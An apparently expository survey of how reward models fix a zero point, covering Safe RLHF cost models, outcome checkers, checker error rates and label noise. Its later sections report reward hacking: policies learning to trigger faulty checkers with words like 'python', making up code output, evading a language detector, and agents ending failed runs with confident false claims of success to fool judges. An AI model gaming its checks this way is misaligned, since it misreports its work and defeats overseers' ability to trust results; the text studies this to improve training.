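The worse response has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs, and the better response does in the easy pairs. The pattern suggests that the penalized models relied less on style, which helped on hard pairs and hurt on easy ones, with no net gain. The model in the first row is the checkpoint that the Skywork team released, so its training may have differed in other ways. The second row nearly matches it, so such differences are less likely to explain the trend.

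Hong and colleagues trained a small policy against the model with λ = 0.001. Its responses were 39% shorter than those of a policy trained against the unpenalized model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. The "7% increase" in the paper's abstract is this 0.6-point gain expressed in relative terms.

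### A safety label as a comparison with an imagined response

Adding a pointwise label to the pairwise loss ties zero to a person's judgment of whether a response is good, which centring does not do. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for harm in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one network to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separately, they judged which of two responses was more harmful.

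The cost model's scores run the opposite way from a reward model's, so a high cost is bad. Let C be the cost, and let the label s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more C_more) − log σ(s_less C_less)

where "more" and "less" refer to the more and less harmful response. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. To explain the other two, Dai and colleagues imagine a response y₀ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is

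σ(C(y) − C(y₀)) = σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y))

If annotators label y harmful, training should raise σ(C(y)), the probability that y is more harmful than y₀, which gives the term −log σ(C(y)). If they label y harmless, y₀ should be the more harmful of the two, which has probability σ(0 − C(y)) = σ(−C(y)) and gives the term −log σ(−C(y)). With s = +1 for harmful and s = −1 for harmless, both terms can be written as −log σ(s C(y)). Each safety label therefore adds a comparison between y and y₀, and nobody has to write y₀.

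These terms are also standard cross-entropy with the label 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". They prevent a prompt's scores from being shifted freely, because raising both costs by the same amount leaves the first term unchanged but makes harmful labels easier to fit and harmless ones harder. The labels can also record that both responses are harmless or that both are harmful, which a comparison alone cannot.

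Dai and colleagues needed this zero because they trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. The weight on the cost rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. They repeated the procedure three times, collecting new responses and labels each time, and measured the cost model's accuracy on test data.

| Accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Model trained on all rounds |
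|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Which of two is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

Classification accuracy fell by about 11 points after the first round. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the model, which probably made the later test data harder. Even so, the share of the policy's responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% in the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds.

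Dai and colleagues also trained a policy using the raw output of a plain safety classifier as its cost, to test whether the comparisons were necessary. GPT-4's evaluations showed significantly less improvement in harmlessness than when the comparisons were used. A classifier only has to put each response on the correct side of zero, so it may not learn that one harmful response is much worse than another. A policy that produces harmful responses needs that information to improve gradually.

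### Does the cost model's zero hold up?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to what the response means. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this can't realistically be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this response 0.80, on the unsafe side of zero. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data, perhaps because the refusal contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

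They also tested the cost model on 1,000 held-out examples from the *Safe RLHF* data. It caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A plain classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on the same data correctly labeled 526 of the unsafe responses and 444 of the safe ones.

The critics' third test used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. A model should answer the harmless prompts helpfully and refuse the harmful ones. The cost model's verdicts on the *Safe RLHF* policy's responses gave 18 correct answers and 14 correct refusals. Human judges counted 221 and 179, and the critics' own classifier, trained on a different set of 2,500 examples, gave 225 and 187.

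The cost model performed badly in these tests, but trigger words may not be the main reason. It flagged 91% of safe responses, and a misplaced zero would also make a model flag nearly everything. Checking whether a higher cutoff separates the safe responses from the unsafe ones would help tell the two explanations apart. The cost model was also right on only 57.8% of the 1,000 held-out examples, far below the roughly 86% that Dai and colleagues reported. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or scored it differently.

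Pandit and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels because a prompt with K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K labels. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators repeatedly judge a second safe response to be more harmful. They calculate that with about five responses, the second one's best-fitting cost becomes positive even though it is labeled "safe".

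This argument does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published. There, every pair brings along the labels of both its responses, so the labels grow in number as fast as the comparisons. Take the same example with one label term for the second response in each comparison. Setting the slope to zero gives

σ(C₂) = σ(C₁ − C₂), so C₂ = C₁ / 2 = −0.45

and the second response stays on the safe side however many comparisons there are. Fixing C₁ also matters. If training can change it, both the comparison and the safety label push it down, which leaves room for C₂ to fall as well. (A second calculation in the paper finds a large loss for correctly ordered costs, but only because it swaps the more and less harmful responses in the formula.)

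The critics' best evidence for their own approach comes from replacing parts of the training procedure. With the original cost model and the original method of enforcing the safety limit, human evaluators judged 64.0% of the policy's responses safe. Replacing only the cost model with the critics' classifier raised this to 75.3%, replacing only the enforcement method raised it to 70.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%.

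This contradicts the earlier finding that a plain classifier makes a worse cost signal. But the classifiers differed in more than their loss. Pandit and colleagues started from a chat-tuned Llama 2 model and deliberately included harmless responses with sensitive words in the training examples they wrote. They also drew the test prompts from their own collection. It remains unclear whether comparisons help once the safety labels are good enough.

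### The same loss for correct and incorrect answers

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, used a nearly identical loss for a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Eurus-RM-7B. Their pairs each contain a correct and an incorrect answer to a problem in mathematics, programming or logic. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r_correct − r_wrong) − log σ(r_correct) − log σ(−r_wrong)

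Setting s = +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one turns this into the *Safe RLHF* loss. The loss pushes the scores of correct answers above that of an imagined response, fixed at 0, and the scores of wrong answers below it. The only structural difference is that every pair here has one +1 label and one −1 label.

The last two terms form an absolute term, since they depend on the level of each score and not on the gap between them. Yuan and colleagues applied it only to these reasoning pairs. They used the pairwise loss alone for 340,000 pairs from a general dataset, UltraFeedback, and about 3,000 safety pairs from UltraSafety. This avoids labeling a chat response bad just because another was better. They then removed parts of the recipe one at a time. AutoJ and MT-Bench in the table measure agreement with human preferences.

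| Training | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | AutoJ mathematics | AutoJ overall | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 82.4 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| No absolute term | 78.3 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| No pairwise term | 80.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 92.5 | 81.9 | 79.6 |
| No UltraSafety | 78.0 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
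| No UltraFeedback or UltraSafety | 73.3 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

(The paper prints the last two RewardBench averages in each other's place. The table gives the values that match the category scores.)

Scores on ordinary chat, the remaining RewardBench category, stayed between 95.1 and 96.8 throughout. The absolute term added 9.5 points on reasoning and 4.1 on the RewardBench average, but made essentially no difference on AutoJ overall or MT-Bench. Removing the pairwise term improved safety and all the AutoJ and MT-Bench results in the table, but lowered the Chat Hard score by 6.8 points. The ten-point jump in AutoJ mathematics probably amounts to only four pairs, because the scores in that column move in steps of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 pairs.

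Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to a difference between reasoning and conversation. A chat prompt can have many valid responses, so it may be enough to learn which of two is better. A reasoning problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones, so they argue that training should raise the scores of correct answers as well as widen the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

The ablation does not test this explanation. RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, and moving the zero point can't change those comparisons, so the absolute term must have helped by changing what the network learned about the responses. It may simply have given the reasoning data more weight. With the term, each reasoning pair contributes three logarithms to the loss instead of one, while each chat pair still contributes one. A fair comparison would give the reasoning pairs the same total weight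 under the pairwise loss. Yuan and colleagues also did not apply the absolute term to chat pairs, so the results can't show that chat and reasoning need different losses.

The absolute term moved the scores as intended. With the pairwise loss alone, wrong answers had positive scores for most of training. With the absolute term added, correct answers ended up above zero and wrong ones below.

Hong and colleagues tested the same loss on UltraFeedback and found it consistently less accurate than the plain pairwise loss. They attribute this to the extra pressure to widen the gap. The labels may matter just as much, since a rejected response in UltraFeedback can still be decent, as in the *Skywork-Reward* data. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' decision to apply the term only to answers that are actually right or wrong.

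### Asking annotators where zero should be

Annotators can also be given a real option in place of the imagined borderline response. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), this "outside option" amounts to accepting none of the responses. A response's score is the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over the outside option. A response that three in four annotators would accept scores log 3, or about 1.1, and one that only one in four would accept scores about −1.1. A positive score means the response is acceptable for the prompt, so a developer can generate a few responses at a time and stop when one scores above zero.

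The data for such an anchor may already exist. Wang and colleagues discarded the "Neither response is valid" annotations, in which annotators had in effect chosen the outside option over both responses.

One boundary fixes where zero lies, but some reward models also estimate how uncertain a response's quality is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats quality as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine either. Its solution is to ask whether each response is better than a low standard τ₁ and whether it is better than a high standard τ₂.

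Let z₁ and z₂ be the two probabilities of "yes" converted to standard normal units, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

z₁ = (r − τ₁) / s and z₂ = (r − τ₂) / s

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s z₁. If the standards are 0 and 1, and the probabilities are 84% and 50%, both r and s are about 1. But the scores will be inconsistent unless annotators apply the two standards consistently across prompts.

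### Zero when there is no separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on labeled responses. They use an implicit reward, which compares how likely a response is under the policy with how likely it was under the starting model:

implicit reward = β log(probability now / probability at the start)

where β is a positive constant. This quantity has a natural zero, "as likely as before". A developer can't shift it freely for a prompt either, because that would multiply the probabilities of all responses by the same factor and they would no longer add up to 1.

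Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit rewards of a chosen and a rejected response into the pairwise loss. Only their gap counts, so both responses can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Three alternatives compare each response with a reference point instead:

- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from individual responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its zero is an estimate of the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, so the reference point moves during training.
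- Binary classifier optimization (BCO) uses the same kind of labels with cross-entropy. It places zero halfway between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses.
- Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which uses pairs or numerical scores, keeps zero at the starting model's probability. It pushes good responses above that level and bad ones below it.

*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) describes another variant, which learns its reference point during training by using a dummy token in place of a response.

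Yuan and colleagues arrived at their hypothesis about reasoning by comparing DPO, KTO and NCA. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 46.5 across their reasoning and instruction-following tests. DPO lowered the average to 44.5, while KTO raised it to 48.8 and NCA to 48.1. At the end of training, the implicit reward of the correct answers was highest under KTO (0.4), followed by NCA (0.16) and DPO (−1.26), the same order as the test scores.

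Three methods are too few to establish that the sign of the reward caused the difference, and the pattern depended on the data. DPO again did worst when a Llama 3 model was trained on the original dataset. But on a larger mixture that added responses from open models, DPO scored 51.0, slightly ahead of NCA at 50.8 and behind KTO at 52.2.

The hypothesis also fits a policy better than a reward model. A policy has a fixed amount of probability to distribute, so when a correct answer's implicit reward falls, the policy produces that answer less often. A reward model's scores have no fixed total, so it can lower every answer's score on a problem by 10 and still rank the correct one highest.

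## Zero for a wrong answer, and what happens when the checker errs

When a question has a known answer, a program called a checker can label the responses. It compares the final answer in each response with the answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A 0 in this outcome label means that the checker found no match. It is meant to indicate a wrong answer, which is clearer than indicating that a response lost a comparison, but checkers also give 0 to some right answers.

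### Training on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, kept 7,500 for training, and worked in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on written solutions for two passes through the data. With more passes its solutions became too alike.
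2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all.
3. They labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
4. They trained a second network, which they called a verifier, to predict these labels with squared error.

The model generated 100 solutions to each new problem, and the one the verifier scored highest became its answer. This let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. Using cross-entropy instead of squared error made almost no difference, as one would expect with best-of-N sampling.

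The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. Sampling more solutions raised accuracy up to about 400 samples, then lowered it. The researchers think this happened because a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues.

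The same recipe now trains reward models for much longer responses. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, applied it to coding agents, language models that repair a software project over many steps of reading and editing code. They labeled each run by whether the repaired code passed the tests for that task. Their reward model reads the whole run and outputs YES or NO, and its score is

e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no)) = σ(l_yes − l_no)

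where l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two words. Training it to output the right word is therefore nearly the same as cross-entropy with labels 1 and 0. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, picking the best of 32 runs raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one, Qwen3-Coder-Max.

Two of the team's early reward models looked about equally good at choosing among runs, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training collapse. The model that caused the collapse was worse at separating solved from unsolved runs overall, and its scores were about three times as far from the true success rates.

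### What the score estimates

With labels 0 and 1 and squared error, the score estimates the probability that a response matches the answer key. The network has no access to the key, so it learns the success rate among responses it represents similarly.

The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), and each prediction gets the label of the finished solution. The score at any point in a solution therefore estimates how often the generator reaches the right answer from there. This verifier learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, but it eventually performed better and overfitted less.

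A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a response to "What is 17 × 24?" gives 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adds them to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the response gets the label 1, just like a sound solution.

The damage depends on how often such reasoning reaches the right answer. If careless arithmetic does so one time in twenty, its average label is 0.05, and the reward model learns to score it low despite the occasional 1. A blind guess averages 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options and 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. Outcome labels penalize bad reasoning only to the extent that it produces wrong answers. In one published example from Cobbe and colleagues that fits this account, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer with a faulty explanation. Developers who want to judge the reasoning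 itself can label each step, but this costs more.

### Problems with nearly all wrong or all right answers

Suppose half of the training problems are easy, with 95% of sampled answers right, and half are hard, with 5% right. The labels balance overall, but a reward model can predict them well from the problem alone. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, its average cross-entropy is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 0.5. It classifies 95% of answers correctly but is useless for best-of-N sampling, because it gives all answers to a problem the same score.

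Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem removes this incentive. *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains a generator and a verifier together, argues that such balancing is equivalent to an implicit form of preference training. A short calculation shows why. Take one right and one wrong answer to a problem, and raise both scores by the same small amount. The slope of the cross-entropy is

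σ(r_wrong) − (1 − σ(r_right))

which is zero when the two estimated probabilities add up to 1. That condition is the same for easy and hard problems, so only the gap between the answers is left to learn. As with pairs, this discards how good a problem's answers are overall, along with any problem that has no right answer.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) pairs programs that pass their tests with programs that fail, and applies the pairwise loss to scores confined between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores can therefore never exceed 1. Since σ(1) is only about 0.73, the loss still has a gradient of about 0.27 pushing the scores apart even when the gap is 1. This tends to drive right programs to 1 and wrong ones to 0, so the limits of the scale anchor the scores.

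Imbalance can do more damage when developers train the reward model by reinforcement learning. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model critique mathematical solutions, end each critique with True or False, and earn a reward for the right verdict. Wrong solutions outnumbered right ones, and the model tended to learn to answer False every time. (If three in four solutions are wrong, always answering False earns 75% of the possible reward.) The researchers then balanced the two classes and kept only cases with a success rate below 60%, to focus training on right answers that are in the minority.

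They used the resulting verifier to weight the votes of 16 solutions to each problem. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, this solved 58.2% of test problems, compared with 55.7% for a plain majority vote and 55.5% for the verifier before reinforcement learning. With 7-billion-parameter models, the figures were 63.0%, 61.8% and 62.2%. The gains reflect the whole reinforcement learning stage, so they don't isolate the effect of balancing. *AgentV-RL* (2026), whose verifier earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, similarly drops groups of verdicts that nearly all earn the same reward.

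Shum and colleagues measured the effect of the ratio more directly by varying the mix of right and wrong runs while holding the amount of training data fixed. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen solved run scores higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, and calibration error is the average distance between the scores and the actual success rates.

| Right to wrong runs in training | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Solved with best of 32, Flash | Solved with best of 32, Max |
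|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The researchers recommend a 2:1 ratio of right to wrong runs. The ratio barely affects ranking, but the calibration error at 1:8 is more than four times as large as at 2:1. Most of the extra error probably comes from the constant shift in scores that weighting one class produces under cross-entropy. Only 11% of runs in the 1:8 data are right, whereas Max solves 67% of its test runs. Going from odds of 2:1 to 1:8 lowers every score by log 16, or about 2.8, so a run with an even chance of being right would get an estimated probability of 0.06. Adding the constant back would repair much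 of the error without any retraining. The shift wouldn't explain everything, since 1:4 did better than 1:2 on nearly every measure, and the skewed sets also contain fewer right runs because the total is fixed.

Other developers keep all the data and reweight it. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a small classifier that detects errors in medical reasoning. Errors made up only 26% of its training data, so each was given a weight of 3, and results were robust for weights from 2 to 5. The same derivation predicts this, because moving the weight from 2 to 5 shifts every score by about 0.9 without changing the ranking, and the study's evaluation measures depend only on ranking.

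Labels can also skew toward correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), most of a strong model's intermediate answers are correct, so the correct ones get less weight. *TIM-PRM* (2025) gives extra weight to samples with a mistake, to keep the model from labeling everything correct. But a single weight for the whole dataset can't help with the easy and hard problems above, where the labels already balance overall.

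### What checker errors do to the average label

Let f_n be the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker labels 0, and f_p the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it labels 1. A response with probability p of being right gets the label 1 in two ways: it is right and the checker accepts it, or it is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway. Its average label is

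(1 − f_n)p + f_p(1 − p) = f_p + (1 − f_n − f_p)p

If the checker's false negative rate f_n and false positive rate f_p are the same for all responses, its errors multiply the difference in average label between any two responses by 1 − f_n − f_p. The order of the responses stays the same as long as f_n + f_p is below 1. With f_n = 0.14 and f_p = 0.01, responses with probabilities p = 0.9 and p = 0.5 of being correct get average labels of 0.775 and 0.435. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.34, so the reward model needs more data to detect it. When f_n + f_p = 1, the labels carry no information, and above 1 the order reverses.

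Under cross-entropy, checker errors also limit how far the scores spread. The loss is now lowest when an answer that is certainly right scores log(0.86 / 0.14), or 1.8, and one that is certainly wrong scores log(0.01 / 0.99), or −4.6. The score of "398" therefore has a lower limit, whereas under a perfect checker it would keep falling.

The order is no longer safe when the error rate depends on something the reward model can see. Suppose a response gives the right answer as "four hundred and eight", and the checker rejects 60% of right answers in such an unusual form. The average label is 0.40. Another response uses plain digits, has an even chance of being right, and faces a checker with f_n = 0.05 and f_p = 0.02. It averages

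0.02 + 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.485

so the reward model prefers a coin toss in digits to a certainty in words. Any answer in digits with more than a 41% chance of being right would win. More data from the same checker only makes the reward model surer of this ranking. Converting the labels to pairs doesn't help either, because the gap in log-odds still favors the answer in digits, by 0.35.

A developer who knows the error rates for each format can undo the damage by replacing each label t with

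(t − f_p) / (1 − f_n − f_p)

The average of the new labels is p again. For answers in digits, 0 becomes −0.02 and 1 becomes 1.05. For answers in words, if f_p is again 0.02, 0 becomes −0.05 and 1 becomes 2.58, so the rare acceptances of this unusual format count more than double. Such large labels make training noisier, which is why this correction works poorly when 1 − f_n − f_p is small.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports on a related correction for training policies, which estimates f_n by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. With artificial false negatives that depended on format, the corrected policy scored 31.2 and the uncorrected one 20.4. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the answer key contained the policy's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true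 error rates.

### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers for mathematics mostly use hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes how these rules can fail when equivalent answers differ in wording or units. According to the survey, that study found that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right. On mathematics they recognize 86% to 93% of right answers on average, which puts f_n between 0.07 and 0.14. On general science they recognize only 35% to 58%, so an f_n of 0.6 is plausible.

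*TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the responses that one rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. The checker made these errors mostly because the response or the answer key contained ordinary words. This figure is the share of zeros that are mistaken, whereas f_n is the share of right responses that get a zero. If every response the checker accepts is right, f_n is about 0.28 when it accepts half of all responses and about 0.09 when it accepts 80%. The share of mistaken zeros may be more useful for training a reward model, since it describes the negative examples in the training data.

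Different checkers err in different directions. The error rates in this table come from Gupta and Joshi; the last column applies the formula above.

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Factor 1 − f_n − f_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on the MATH-500 test | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| A language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| A mathematics reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

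A checker's setup matters as much as its type. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right number was 10,000 or more. Tests for computer programs tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because they leave cases out. On 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an attacker with several attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

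Rule-based checkers are rarely wrong when they accept an answer, so rechecking the answers they scored zero helps most. *TinyV* does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that looks only at rejected answers. According to the survey, this improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A more accurate checker doesn't always improve the policy this much. xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a popular rule-based checker but improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

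### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

During training, a policy can drift towards responses that the checker wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to a perfect checker. They used the checker to reward two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for adding and subtracting decimal numbers. Without the faults, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

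| Fault in the checker | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Learned more slowly, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers that use a common mathematical notation | Dropped the notation, then learned normally |
| Rejects all answers in English | Learned after a long delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalled below its potential |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled below its potential |
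| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapsed |

False negatives mostly slow training. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated words until the language detector misclassified its text. A policy can learn despite such a fault only if it has a way around it. If a checker rejects every answer in some field, the policy gets no signal in that field.

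False positives did lasting harm, and the amount depended on which word triggered them. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. A response can open with "Certainly" and still solve the problem, but to work in "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive under the perfect checker. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value faded away during training.

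The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the policy would be. In one comparison, two checkers accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, but one accepted them on both sides and the other on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first but produced a worse policy, apparently because it consistently pushed answers in the same direction. Where training would otherwise have plateaued, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to reduce the problem to a delay. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

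These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial faults, and the checker rewarded the policy directly. A reward model trained on the same labels would probably learn the trigger too if enough training responses contained it, because the presence of the word "python" predicts the label 1 perfectly and is much easier to learn than arithmetic. If the trigger were rare, the reward model might never learn it, and would then be safer than the checker that labeled its data.

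### False successes in computer-use tasks

Many tasks have no answer key. When an agent is asked to book a table on a website or edit a file, someone has to check what it did, and developers increasingly give this job to a language model that can read screenshots. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 human-labeled runs, 43% of which were successful.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8 (since superseded), was right on 89.7% of runs. Together, the judges wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, and two-thirds of all their errors were accepting an unfinished task as done. On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge scored 69.7%, no better than one that always answers "failed".

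The judges appear to rely on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to get the label 1. A policy can easily learn to produce such a claim, just as it can learn to produce "Certainly".

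Sun, Cheng and colleagues then trained their own reward models, called OS-Shepherd, on labels from several strong judges. They kept only the runs on which the judges were nearly unanimous, about 85% of the total, and balanced successes with failures. After this training, they added a round of reinforcement learning aimed at false successes. The table shows their results for the 9-billion-parameter model, converted into the error rates used above.

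| Model and test set | Successes rejected (f_n) | Failures accepted (f_p) | Factor 1 − f_n − f_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, all runs | 1.1% | 40.1% | 0.59 |
| After training, all runs | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.73 |
| Before training, hard runs | 2.3% | 85.9% | 0.12 |
| After training, hard runs | 33.7% | 42.4% | 0.24 |

Training made the model much stricter, but it also rejected more successes. This is probably acceptable for a reward in policy training, since false positives did much more harm than false negatives in the arithmetic experiments. But requiring judges to be unanimous doesn't filter out mistakes they all share, and the same study found that judges tend to make the same mistakes on the same runs.

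### Finding wrong labels in preference data

Preference pairs have no answer key, and annotators often disagree. In early 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, looked for labeling mistakes by training ten reward models on the same pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each in a different random order. For each pair, the paper subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. A negative average means that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher, even though they were trained to prefer the chosen one.

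About 25% of the pairs had a negative average. In one, the prompt asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one offers useful advice. GPT-4 labeled a separate validation set and agreed with the human label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of pairs near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

Reward models trained only on the lowest tenth of the data, or only on the next-lowest tenth, did worse than chance. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs made the pairs useful. Models trained on the next fifth learned almost nothing. The researchers then trained reward models on all the data with various repairs, trained a policy against each, and had GPT-4 compare those policies with one trained against an unrepaired reward model.

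| Repair | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels of the lowest 10% | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Require larger gaps for clearer pairs | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 |
| Both | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 |
| Larger gaps, with softened labels | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 |

(Softened labels treat each preference as probable instead of certain, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap instead of an infinite one.) Swapping labels helped a great deal with harmlessness and made no difference to helpfulness, possibly because more of the harmlessness labels were wrong in a way the vote could detect. GPT-4 was the judge both here and in the check on the labels, so its biases may affect both results.

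The vote works when mistakes are scattered, because each reward model then learns the majority pattern and contradicts the exceptions. But if annotators consistently prefer longer answers, all ten models learn that preference, and the vote confirms the bias. Gupta and Joshi cite work from 2026 that suggests this is a real limit. It tested agents that learn from preferences, with errors that depended on features of the behavior being compared. In some settings these errors significantly degraded a leading noise-resistant method, and a method with no explicit defense against noise often did better.

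## Labels between right and wrong: neutral steps, abstentions and graded scores

Some responses are hard to label even with a perfect checker. "I am not sure" contains no error but doesn't answer the question, and a step of reasoning can be true without bringing the solution any closer. Developers can give such cases a third label between right and wrong. The ranking then depends on the value of that label, whereas with only two labels the choice of numbers doesn't affect it.

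### Neutral steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Suppose a policy answers "What is 17 × 24?" in four steps:

1. 17 × 20 = 340.
2. That leaves the rest of the multiplication.
3. 17 × 4 = 58.
4. 340 + 58 = 398.

An outcome label gives the whole solution a 0, while step labels can place the mistake in step 3.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The labelers' instructions define a neutral step as reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress, and every other step is negative. Step 1 above is therefore positive, step 2 neutral and step 3 negative.

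The paper's main text describes neutral differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor but technically valid suggestion. A harmless remark and a misleading one could then get the same label, although a developer would probably want to treat them differently.

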